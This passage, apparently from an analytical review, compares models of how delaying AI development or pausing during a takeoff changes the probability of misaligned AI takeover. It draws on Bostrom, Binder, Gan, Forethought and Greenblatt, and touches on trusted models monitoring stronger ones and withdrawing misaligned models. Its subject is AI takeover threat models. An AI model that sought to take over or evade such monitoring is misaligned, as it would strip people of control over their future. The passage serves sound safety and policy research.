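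Growth in effort offsets only part of the effect of diminishing returns. If effort grows by 20 percent a year and k is adjusted so that the probability of catastrophe is still 50 percent in year 10, the probability falls to 38 percent by year 15, compared with 44 percent with constant effort and 32 percent with steady progress.

The gains also depend on the field continuing to grow. If it stops growing after year 20 but keeps its staff, its 30th year adds 0.034 instead of 0.092. So if the field runs out of money or recruits during a long delay, extrapolating from a shorter delay would overstate the long delay's value.

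### One point a year, and other dangers

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses a similar offset to estimate the value of a delay. It predicts that easy results will run out, but that there will be more researchers and more relevant work as superintelligence approaches. Its guess is that these effects roughly cancel, so the risk falls linearly. It starts from a 50 percent chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe, and assumes that each year of research lowers this by about one percentage point. At that rate, alignment would take about 50 years.

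One critic doubted that going from 2 percent to 1 percent would be as quick as going from 50 to 49. The formula for protection supports that objection, because the step from 50 to 49 percent requires 0.029 units of protection and the step from 2 to 1 requires 0.70, about 24 times as much. A straight line is a reasonable approximation for the first decade or so, but research would have to speed up enormously for progress to follow that line until the end.

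The paper then compares the gain from a year's delay with the other dangers humanity faces in that year, which an aligned superintelligence might prevent. Using estimates from Ord's book *The Precipice*, it puts existential risk per century at 1 in 10,000 each for natural disasters and natural pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Together these risks amount to about 0.003 percent a year, roughly 1/300 of the assumed gain from alignment research.

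The case for delaying AI depends partly on the risks from other new technologies. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers add up to about 8 percent over the century, close to the 10 percent Ord gives for AI. Spread evenly, the 8 percent would come to about 0.09 percent a year, and delaying AI would still look worthwhile. But much of the risk may come all at once, when someone first develops a particular technology. If superintelligence arrived before that, humanity would have its help, so the order in which the technologies arrive matters as well as the length of the delay. The paper therefore recommends slowing down all the risky technologies together, if countries can coordinate well enough.

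It also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end all other existential risk. If the superintelligence ended only half of that risk, each year of delay would do half as much harm, and longer delays would be worthwhile.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose waiting adds a constant hazard b each year, and that this hazard ends if people launch a superintelligence and it turns out to be aligned. The chance of a good outcome after waiting until year t is

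e^(−bt) · (1 − P(t)).

Waiting longer raises this chance as long as the probability of success, 1 − P, grows each year by a fraction larger than b. Bostrom attributes this rule to a minimal model by Binder (2021). In terms of protection, the condition is H · S′ > b, so a year of research has to remove more hazard than the year of waiting adds.

At year 10 in the common comparison, waiting another year is worthwhile if it adds a hazard of less than 0.083 in the steady-progress case, 0.042 in the square-root case, 0.032 in the logarithmic case and 0.22 in the serial case. With a waiting hazard of 0.01 a year, the best waiting times are as follows.

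| Assumption | Best wait | Risk from AI at launch | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 28 years | 8 percent | 70 percent |
| Square root | 30 years | 25 percent | 56 percent |
| Logarithmic | 23 years | 38 percent | 50 percent |
| Ten serial stages | 19 years | 2 percent | 81 percent |

The best waiting times differ by a factor of less than two, but the risk worth accepting at the end of the wait differs by a factor of almost 20. Diminishing returns don't shorten the best wait much here, because the slower fields still have a lot of danger to remove.

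The serial case also shows that Binder's condition is reliable only where the gains from waiting don't rise later. At the start, another year of research has almost no chance of completing the tenth stage, so it removes less hazard than waiting adds. Someone who judged each year separately would launch at once and have a 10 percent chance of success, instead of waiting 19 years for an 81 percent chance.

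If P falls exponentially at a rate r, Binder's model has a simple solution. People should wait until the probability that launching causes a catastrophe has fallen to

b / (b + r).

Suppose the danger from launching falls by 10 percent a year, so r is 0.105, and the background chance of extinction is 0.1 percent a year. People should then launch when the probability of catastrophe is about 1 percent. The starting risk affects how long they wait but not the risk they should accept. Faster research lowers that risk and shortens the wait. If the danger halves every year, they can launch at 0.14 percent. Starting from 50 percent, they reach that level in 8 years, whereas with a 10 percent annual decline they need 38 years to reach 1 percent.

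As long as the background hazard never falls below some minimum, people should eventually launch even a very dangerous system, because waiting forever makes extinction certain. Binder also points out that different decision makers face different background hazards. A government that feared a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would accept a 9 percent risk from AI. Publishing a safety technique could therefore raise the danger to humanity. For example, if the technique lowered the risk from 12 percent to 8, the government would launch, when otherwise everyone would have waited until the risk fell to 1 percent.

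In these models, alignment research can't reduce the waiting hazard. But in Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers both the state hazard from AI systems already in use and the danger from new capabilities. If both hazards shrink by the same factor e^(−S), that factor cancels, and waiting is worthwhile as long as H₀ · S′ exceeds the state hazard that would exist with no research. With steady progress, that comparison never changes, so the best choice in the model is either to wait indefinitely or not to wait at all. An intermediate date is best only if S′ declines or waiting has some other downside.

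### Counting the lives of people now alive

Bostrom includes a much larger loss from waiting, the ordinary deaths of people who might have lived to benefit from superintelligence. In the basic model, a person now alive would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, which corresponds to a mortality hazard of m₀ = 0.025 a year. After a successful launch, better medicine holds everyone's hazard at that of a healthy 20-year-old, m₁ = 0.0007 a year, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years.

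If the probability that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and declines at a rate r, the launch date that maximizes the expected remaining years of life is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀ · (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately. Setting t* to zero shows that waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The table shows this threshold alongside some of Bostrom's optimal waiting times.

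| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait from 20 percent | From 50 percent | From 80 percent | From 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 93 percent | none | none | none | 58 years |
| 1 percent | 69 percent | none | none | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
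| 90 percent | 1 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

At a starting risk of 50 percent, the optimal delay ranges from zero to more than nine years, depending only on the speed of research.

Much of the disagreement between models of delay comes from what they count as a loss. If the danger falls by 10 percent a year from an initial 50 percent, the same calculation gives very different answers for different costs of waiting:

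| Cost of waiting | Yearly hazard | Risk accepted at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters, war and environmental damage | 0.003 percent | 0.03 percent | about 70 years |
| Binder's background risk of extinction | 0.1 percent | 0.9 percent | 38 years |
| A government's fear of its own destruction | 1 percent | 9 percent | 17 years |
| Deaths of people now alive | 2.5 percent | 19 percent | 9 years |

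Alignment research is equally productive in every row. Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people now alive. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and someone who gives them equal weight would consider ordinary deaths a far smaller loss than extinction. Bostrom cites an earlier paper arguing that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

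Assumptions about the value of future life matter most when research reduces risk slowly. When an initial risk of 50 percent falls by 1 percent a year, discounting future years of life by 3 percent a year raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. When the risk falls by 50 percent a year, the best wait is 3.9 years with or without the discount. Making life after superintelligence twice as good shortens the wait, for example from 11.3 years to 6.7 with the discount and a 10 percent yearly fall in risk.

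#### A pause just before launch

Bostrom also considers a case in which the speed of safety progress changes. Before AGI exists, researchers make moderate progress by studying weaker systems and developing theory. Once they have AGI, they progress very quickly for weeks or months, then fairly quickly for about another year. Progress then returns to a moderate speed for several years and finally becomes very slow.

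If alignment progress is fastest just after AGI becomes possible, the best policy is often to pause for a few months or years at that point. In some scenarios it is worth reaching AGI sooner to start this fast period. A year's delay before AGI can therefore do harm while a year's pause after it helps, even if both postpone the launch by the same amount. This result depends on the assumed burst of progress, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements.

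An extra year can also provide information about how dangerous a system is. Bostrom models this with a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. If the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, the average is 50 percent. A single failed test raises it to 80 percent, and a pass lowers it to 20. Developers who can run such tests should launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. The information is worth nothing if they would launch on the same date whatever the result.

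The paper doesn't estimate how likely it is that treatments for aging will be developed without AGI, which is a large gap in its model. Bostrom acknowledges that such treatments could make much longer waits worthwhile. If the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90 percent, a 50-year wait could result in fewer deaths than a 10-year wait would at today's rate. A critic objected that the paper's advice to launch early depends on how likely these treatments are.

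Bostrom doesn't recommend particular policies based on these dates, because real pauses can go wrong. A pause could push development into secret or military projects, or use up public support before it would help most. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively once it ended. These effects would raise H₀ in the formula for the value of a year, which could cancel the protection that researchers gained.

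### Letting alignment or catastrophe come first

The models so far fix an arrival date and calculate the risk on that date. Another approach treats the dates of catastrophe and of a solution to alignment as uncertain, so either could come first.

An entry in the funder Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for essays on AI risk used this approach. It simulated a race between an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe and a solution to alignment thousands of times, with dates drawn from a survey of people concerned about AI risk. A more common way to estimate the danger is to multiply the probabilities of several conditions for a catastrophe, such as that people build powerful AI and that it escapes their control. This gives the chance that every condition will eventually hold, but doesn't account for whether researchers might solve alignment in the meantime.

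The probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. The survey's median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model that used only these medians would always have alignment arrive too late, but the simulation also gave some weight to the answers of the about 20 percent of respondents who expected alignment first.

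The value of a delay depends on how strongly the two dates are correlated. In a simplified example, suppose the dates of catastrophe and of solving alignment follow bell curves centered on 2055 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. If the dates are independent, alignment comes first 36 percent of the time, and delaying the catastrophe by a year raises that to 39 percent. If they are strongly correlated (0.8), because the same scientific advances affect both, alignment comes first only 21 percent of the time, but a year's delay adds 5 points instead of 3. The correlation makes the gap between the dates more predictable, so they are more likely to be close enough for one year to change which comes first.

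In the simulation, moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points per year of delay. That is a tenth of the estimate in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, but the starting risk was also much lower. The contest entry gives the yearly figure with little confidence.

The reduction by a third also overstates the gain in safety. Much of the probability moved from AI catastrophe to other disasters that happened first, such as nuclear war or permanent totalitarian rule. The model treats alignment as a single event that removes all danger from out-of-control AI. If researchers solved it gradually, or if AI developers took years to adopt the solution, solving alignment shortly before AI could cause a catastrophe would not be enough.

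### What else changes with the arrival date

Forethought published what it calls a rough research note comparing worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The note is mainly meant to help people decide which of these worlds to prepare for, but it also covers many effects of a later date that models of alignment research leave out.

Forethought expects the risk of an AI takeover to be lower if AI arrives later. Society would have 8 to 18 more years of progress in fields such as mathematics, philosophy and cybersecurity, with help from AI at today's level. More governments and donors would know about the danger and spend more on reducing it. Capabilities would probably also advance more slowly once AI began to improve itself, leaving more time to use weaker, trusted models to monitor and constrain stronger ones.

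A deliberate delay might not bring all of these benefits. Forethought expects AI to improve more slowly in scenarios where it arrives later, partly because the difficulty that made it arrive late would also slow its progress afterward. If a government postponed AI that was easy to build, people would gain years of research, but AI might then improve as fast as it would have without the delay, or faster if chips had accumulated. Comparing early-arrival and late-arrival scenarios therefore tends to overstate the benefit of deliberately delaying AI.

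#### The value of avoiding takeover

A later date also affects how good the future would be if humanity kept control of AI. Two people at Forethought estimated the chance of a near-best future in that case. They multiplied the chances that the world avoids extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, that people with good enough values are in charge, and that there are no serious mistakes in how people's values develop and combine.

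| Arrival | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both estimates peak in 2035. Forethought thinks a handful of people are more likely to seize power if AI arrives very soon, while China and other authoritarian states are likely to have more influence if it arrives late. A later date also prolongs the period in which people could use early AI to make biological weapons or great powers might go to war over AI.

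These effects can outweigh a large gain in alignment. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 50 percent in 2035. For arrival in 2045 to be equally good overall, that chance would have to rise to 96 percent on the first estimate or 79 percent on the second. In the steady case of the common comparison, it rises from 50 to 81 percent over ten years, which would make the delay worthwhile on the second estimate but not on the first. Between 2027 and 2035, by contrast, both estimates rise, and any reduction in takeover risk adds to the benefit.

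The estimates can't support a firm conclusion. Their levels differ by a factor of three to five, and Forethought says that estimates made on a different day could easily have put the best date in 2027. They do show that someone can expect a delay to help alignment greatly and still oppose it for other reasons.

Forethought's results for individual researchers also differ from its results for the world. It thinks experienced people who can start work immediately may do the most good by preparing for early arrival, when fewer others will have had time to help. On its estimates, someone who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in a 2035 scenario would do better to focus on a 2027 scenario if they could reduce the risk there by more than 1.5 points. Donors may do more good in the 2035 scenario, because new organizations need time to grow and because donors may by then be able to spend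 large sums on research by AI workers.

#### A safer method now than later

Forethought's strongest argument that a later date could raise takeover risk is that today's training methods may be unusually safe. Developers first train current models on human writing, which gives the models a detailed understanding of human values and makes it relatively easy to train them afterward to act on those values. An AI trained from the beginning to win strategy games would have much less of that understanding. The longer superintelligence takes to arrive, the more likely developers are to have switched to a different method.

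In the common comparison, such a switch to a new method would raise H₀, the underlying hazard. If it doubled H₀, researchers making steady progress would need 5.8 years to offset the increase, even if all their earlier results still applied. Moving arrival from year 10 to year 15 would then raise the probability of catastrophe from 50 to 53 percent, instead of lowering it to 32 percent.

The delay would still reduce the average risk unless it made such a switch very likely. If it raised the chance of a switch from zero to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe in year 15 would average 37 percent. The chance of a switch would have to reach about 85 percent to cancel the whole benefit. With logarithmic returns, the original five-year gain is only 6 points, so a chance of about 26 percent would cancel it.

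## A calibrated model of delay and its sensitivity

The comparisons of delays so far use illustrative rates of progress. Gan's takeoff model, set out in four papers in October and November 2026, instead uses a single scenario calibrated to other people's judgments about risk. Its results therefore show what those judgments imply about the value of time.

### How the model works

The model follows one frontier lab through the takeoff, the period in which its capability F goes from 0 (fully automated software engineering) to 1 (AI better than top human experts). Capability grows at the speed

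dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

- K is the lab's compute, which doubles every six months.
- x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, 50 percent at full speed.
- ε is 0.5, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed.
- φ(F) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability F. It rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1.

At full speed the lab finishes in 18 months. Its compute grows eightfold in that time, which alone would make research 2.8 times as fast. Better models multiply this by ten, so research is 28 times as fast at the end as at the start.

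Meanwhile, safety research adds protection at the rate

dS/dt = σ · y(s),

where the safety yield σ is constant in the baseline and the learning multiplier y(s) equals 1 at safety's usual 5 percent share of compute.

The hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Protection reduces both by the same proportion.

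Gan assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally at full speed, and that three quarters of the total hazard comes in the upper half of the capability range, which the lab crosses in the last three months. At full speed, the monthly hazard therefore rises from 0.0047 to 1.20. A month at that final rate would bring a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. Nearly all of the danger comes late, and knowledge never fades in the baseline, so even the earliest research protects against most of the danger.

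### Where the numbers come from

The model takes the scale of the danger from proposals that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. In the project's example, assessors judge that a full-speed takeoff would last a year and a half and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance would fall to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The project also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. It offers the takeoff and risk figures "for the sake of example" and says its team is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

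To turn these judgments into a yield, Gan treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the very start. During the pause, safety research keeps its usual share and the lab's compute stops growing. Afterward, the lab follows its original path. A 75 percent probability is a cumulative hazard of 1.386 and a 40 percent probability is one of 0.511, so σ has to satisfy

0.00235 · (1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + 1.386 · e^(−12σ) = 0.511.

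The total hazard with a year's pause has two parts. The first is the state hazard during the pause, which starts at 0.00235 a month for the initial model and falls as researchers learn. The second is the original hazard, reduced by the year's extra protection. Solving for σ gives 0.086 a month, so each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A year's learning cuts the original hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, and waiting adds 0.018.

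The model therefore provides no evidence that a year's delay would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. That fall is an input, and the yield is only another way of writing it. Someone with a different opinion about what a year could achieve would get a different yield from the same equation:

| Judged probability after a year's pause | Yield σ per month | Later hazard removed by a month of research |
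|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.037 | 3.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.060 | 5.8 percent |
| 40 percent | 0.086 | 8.3 percent |
| 30 percent | 0.117 | 11.0 percent |
| 20 percent | 0.157 | 14.5 percent |

It is also doubtful whether the 40 percent describes a pause. The AI Futures Project prefers a safety-case regime to a simple slowdown because, besides allowing more time for research, it would give companies reasons to withdraw a misaligned model, choose safer but costlier designs and pay for better monitoring. If those measures account for part of the fall in risk, Gan attributes too much of it to research time and overestimates the yield.

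Other features of the fit could make the yield too low. The post doesn't specify how much delay the regime would cause, only that American regulation alone could add at most a year or so. Its average of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies would reach 40 percent in 17 months, which is closer to an 18-month takeoff than to the 30 months that Gan's pause implies. If six months of delay had produced the same fall, the yield would be about 0.17. The AI Futures Project also wants most of the slowdown to come late, when waiting is more dangerous. If Gan had placed the 12-month pause at month 12 instead of month 0, the same judgment would have implied a yield of about 0.13.

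### The value of a month

A short pause has a benefit and a cost, the same two that Binder and Bostrom weigh. The benefit is that a month's learning protects against all the hazard still ahead, A. The cost is a month's exposure to the current model, w. Gan measures the value of a month of pause as the net fall in cumulative hazard,

σ · y(s) · A − w.

At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. In terms of probability, a short pause at the start lowers the risk by about 2.9 percentage points per month. If the lab also moves its idle capability compute into safety research, learning is 2.16 times as fast and the reduction rises to 6.4 points per month. If the lab instead gives all its compute to customers, learning is half as fast and the reduction falls to 1.4 points per month.

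The value of waiting falls as development proceeds, because the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains to protect against. It reaches zero at month 15.9 of 18 if safety gets its usual share of compute, at month 16.7 with the extra safety compute, and at month 14.8 if all compute serves customers. After that point, each month of waiting adds more danger than the learning from it removes.

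If safety research produces no learning, a pause at any date only adds exposure, and so does slower development. In Gan's calibration with no learning, stretching the takeoff by a year through limits on research compute raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A large share of state hazard also counts against delay, but by itself it rarely makes the value of delay negative. In Gan's calibration, state hazard rises steeply with capability, so months spent with weak models add little risk. Even if all the hazard were state hazard, an early pause would still help, and the value of an extra month would reach zero at about month 14.8 instead of 15.9. Delay would always add risk, however fast researchers learned, if all the hazard were state hazard and stayed the same at every capability level, because an extra month would only lengthen the dangerous period. With only step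 hazard, a pause would never increase the risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates the value of a different kind of month, gained by giving slightly less compute to capability research throughout the takeoff. Much of that time comes at dangerous levels of capability. The added knowledge lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.108 and the longer exposure raises it by 0.026, for a net reduction of about 0.083, or 2.1 percentage points of probability. If the yield were only a quarter as high and the risk at full speed were still 75 percent, the two effects would almost cancel. With state hazard only, they would cancel at about half the fitted yield.

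### Early and late pauses

Gan also derives an exact formula for the effect of a long pause. The next table shows the result for a 12-month pause, after which the lab follows the rest of its full-speed path a year late. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Start of the pause | Capability compute moves to safety | Safety keeps its usual share | All compute serves customers |
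|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 15 percent | 40 percent | 57 percent |
| Month 6 | 19 | 43 | 59 |
| Month 12 | 31 | 52 | 65 |
| Month 15 | 50 | 67 | 76 |
| Month 17 | 81 | 90 | 94 |

The 40 percent in the first row is the judgment Gan started from. How the lab uses its compute matters nearly as much as when it pauses. For a pause at month 0, moving the freed compute to safety instead of giving everything to customers lowers the risk by a further 42 points without lengthening the delay. Gan also considers a lab that puts all its compute into safety for a year and then develops at the original pace, with all spare compute still going to safety. At the fitted yield, that leaves a 2 percent risk, but customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of five years' service value.

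These figures assume that the lab holds its research compute to the original schedule after the pause. In practice, its compute would have grown during the pause. A lab that pauses for the first 12 months and then resumes with its full research share has four times as much compute and finishes only 5.2 months late. It spends less time at the most dangerous levels, so the pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing. Without learning, a pause lowers the risk only if it starts before month 12.8, because in later pauses the exposure during the pause outweighs the time saved afterward.

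The faster finish also gives safety researchers fewer months. If the lab pauses at month 1.5, moves capability compute to safety, and then resumes with its full research share, the risk is 20 percent, compared with 15 percent for the pause at month 0 in the table. The benefit of catching up depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. If very fast progress is more dangerous per unit of capability, a burst of development after a pause could raise the risk. The AI Futures Project worries that compute left unused during an international agreement could feed a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

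#### When waiting to pause pays

Early pauses do best in the baseline because the yield is constant and knowledge keeps its full value. Gan tests both assumptions for the 12-month pause that moves capability compute to safety:

| Yield at the end compared with the start | Share of initial knowledge that protects the final model | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
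|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Fading knowledge lowers the value of the pause by about 16 points but hardly changes the best time for it. Waiting produces a noticeable gain only when the yield also triples, and even then the gain is just 3 points. In a 36-month takeoff, where the lab has longer to improve its models before the danger peaks, the best start under the same combination is month 26 and the gain is 6 points.

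Supporters of late pauses, such as the AI Futures Project, may expect a much larger rise in yield. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* argues that, when a lead is short, it is probably best to accept some risk of losing control earlier to have more time later to make the handoff to AI systems safe. But in Gan's model, a steeper rise in yield isn't enough by itself to justify a late pause. If the yield rose tenfold and no knowledge faded, the best start would be around month 6, and waiting until then would gain only about one point. Most of the rise in capability comes in the last few months, so by month 6 the yield would be only 26 percent higher.

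Within the model, the strongest argument for a late pause is therefore that early results won't carry over to the final systems. If they carry over poorly enough, almost all useful protection has to come from research on systems near the end of the takeoff.

### The same year under different rules

Governments could also delay AI with rules that spread the extra time over the takeoff. Gan compares several, each adjusted so that no capability level arrives more than 12 months late:

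- Compute floors reserve 25 percent of compute for safety and about two thirds for customers, which leaves 7.7 percent for capability research in the baseline.
- A pause stops capability research for 12 months, at the best date, and either moves the freed compute to safety or gives all compute to customers.
- A lag lets the lab use only older models for capability research.
- A ceiling caps the monthly hazard. A lab that reaches the cap slows down just enough to stay under it and moves the freed compute to safety.

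The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off a 75 percent risk. Negative numbers mean that the rule raises the risk.

| Version of safety research | Compute floors | Pause, compute to safety | Pause, compute to customers | Lag | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59 | 55 | 12 | 7 | 11 |
| Yield a quarter as high | 15 | 21 | 6 | −12 | −25 |
| Yield triples during the takeoff | 63 | 55 | 13 | 19 | 65 |
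| Half of knowledge carries over | 47 | 42 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| Learning grows with the amount of compute | 71 | 68 | 17 | 36 | 74 |
| State hazard continues after the takeoff | 64 | 56 | 12 | 30 | 52 |

In the baseline, the same 12-month limit on delay can lower the risk by anywhere from 7 to 59 points. The compute floors do well largely because they multiply safety's share by five. Raising that share without slowing capability research lowers the risk by 29 points, more than the lag, the ceiling or the pause that serves customers. In a companion paper, Gan finds that taking extra safety compute from customers and using it mostly early on lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent with no delay. If the risk at full speed is instead 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

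The ceiling does poorly, even though it is the only rule that limits danger directly, because the lab stays near the cap for so long. It reaches the cap of 0.049 a month at about month 13 and remains near it for well over a year, which adds more than 0.8 to the cumulative hazard. With a lower yield, the lab needs longer to build up enough protection to finish, so the hazard stays at the cap for more months. The ceiling causes 12 months of delay at the fitted yield, 25 at half that yield and 52 at a quarter.

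The last four rows also show the basis for the AI Futures Project's preference for risk limits over fixed shares of compute. In the baseline, the compute floors outperform the ceiling by 48 points. If the yield triples, or if learning grows with the lab's total compute, the ceiling is slightly better, because the lab then learns much more in the late months. Gan's rule for staying under the ceiling is also simple, and a lab could comply in ways that left less risk.

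The single-lab model treats the rival country as a fixed limit on delay. When Gan adds a rival that keeps racing, the lag and the ceiling lower the leading country's risk but raise the world's, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the rival can catch up at high capability. An agreed pause avoids this, but it becomes harder to enforce as chips accumulate. In Gan's example, a rival that secretly resumed development at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, while one that resumed two years later would need only 5.7 months.

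### Which assumptions matter most

The next table ranks assumptions by how much changing each one alone alters the benefit of an early pause. The pause lasts 12 months, starts at month 0 and moves capability compute to safety, as in the earlier table. The last column gives the benefit of a month gained by slowing capability research slightly throughout the takeoff. Both benefits are percentage-point falls in the probability of catastrophe, with baseline values of 60 for the pause and 2.1 for the month gained by slowing. Gan's papers report some of these results, and the others follow from their formulas.

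| Assumption | Values | Fall from a year's early pause | Fall from a month of slower research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety yield | none, a quarter, fitted, 1.5 times | −0.7, 19, 60, 70 | −0.7, 0, 2.1, 3.4 |
| Risk at full speed | 5, 25, 75 percent | 4, 22, 60 | 0.3, 1.3, 2.1 |
| Returns to safety compute | weak, baseline, strong | 37, 60, 74 | 2.1 in all three |
| Knowledge that carries over to the final model | half, all | 44, 60 | 1.2, 2.1 |
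| Length of a full-speed takeoff | 9, 18, 36 months | 60 in all three | 1.2, 2.1, 2.6 |
| State hazard's share of the total | 25, 50, 75 percent | 60 in all three | 2.3, 2.1, 1.8 |

The yield ranks first on both measures, and its plausible range is also the least certain because nobody has measured it. The risk at full speed ranks second. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent for similar outcomes. Those estimates include worlds without a full-speed takeoff, so the risk given such a takeoff should be higher. A lower starting risk leaves fewer percentage points to remove but hardly changes the proportion removed. The early pause removes 80 percent of a starting risk of 75 percent, and 88 percent of a starting risk of 5 percent.

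Returns to safety compute affect the benefit of a delay only if the delay also raises safety's share of compute. In the weak case, 90 percent of learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest grows with the 0.2 power of that share. In the strong case, all learning depends on compute and grows with the 0.8 power. The benefit of a pause that multiplies the share by eleven is 37 points larger in the strong case than in the weak case, but the benefit of a slowdown that leaves the share at 5 percent is the same in both.

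The length of the takeoff and the share of state hazard hardly change the results for the early pause, partly by construction. Whenever Gan changes either one, he also adjusts the yield so that a year's pause at the usual safety share still leads to a 40 percent risk. Both matter more for a slowdown spread over the whole takeoff. A 9-month takeoff concentrates the same total danger in half the time, so each added month brings more exposure. The AI Futures Project's published forecasts of the takeoff's length have medians between 9 and 18 months, but 90th percentiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years.

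#### Two ways to doubt the yield

The table keeps the risk at full speed at 75 percent when the yield changes. That suits someone who is confident of the 75 percent but not of how much research contributes. Someone else may have firm views about how dangerous the models would be without any safety research. For that person, a lower yield also means a higher risk at full speed, because researchers learn less during the original 18 months. Gan uses both conventions, and they give very different values for the same early pause:

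| Yield compared with the fitted value | Fall in risk if full-speed risk stays at 75 percent | Full-speed risk if the underlying dangers stay the same | Fall in risk if the underlying dangers stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 19 points | 98 percent | 9 points |
| Half | 37 | 94 | 34 |
| Fitted | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| 1.5 times | 70 | 51 | 48 |
| Twice | 73 | 32 | 31 |

More productive research always makes the pause more valuable if the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent. If the underlying dangers stay the same instead, the pause is most valuable when research productivity is near the fitted yield. The lab removes much of the danger without a pause when research is very productive, and a year of very unproductive research makes little difference. Evidence that safety research works better than expected could therefore strengthen or weaken the case for delay, depending on whether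 it also lowers the estimate of the risk at full speed.

### Greenblatt's plans

Another set of judgments covers much longer delays. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations that differ in how much political will exists to reduce the danger:

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | Judged risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 7 percent |
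| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | |
| C | A leading AI company, which spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | Little or none | |
| E | Almost nobody | None | 75 percent |

Greenblatt judges that the risks for plans B to D lie between those two figures.

Cutting the risk from 75 to 7 percent means dividing the cumulative hazard by 19, which takes 2.95 units of protection. Over ten years, that is about 0.3 units a year, less than a third of the 1.03 in Gan's calibration. If Gan's rate held for ten years, a pause at the start of the takeoff would leave a risk of only 2.7 percent, nearly all of it from keeping the initial model in use during the pause.

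But plans E and A differ in more than time. Plan A also has governments that cooperate, heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff, while Plan E has almost no safety effort. These differences would account for some of the fall in risk even if both plans had the same number of years. If greater effort alone lowered the risk from 75 to 40 percent, the ten years would account for the remaining 1.95 units of protection, or about 0.2 a year. We can't tell from the two risk estimates how much of the reduction is due to time. To isolate its effect, Greenblatt would have to estimate the risk for the same level of political will with different amounts of lead time.

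Greenblatt's lower average and Gan's yield for a single year could both be right. If researchers solved the easier problems first, the first year of extra research might add a full unit of protection and later years much less. Some of the remaining 7 percent may also come from dangers that more research can't remove, such as a country breaking the agreement. In either case, extending Gan's constant yield from one year to ten would make a long delay look safer than Greenblatt expects.

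The two sources give the same figure, 75 percent, but this adds little confidence. Both figures are judgments about a takeoff that hasn't happened, and the AI Futures Project cites estimates for plans of this kind in its own argument for a slowdown.
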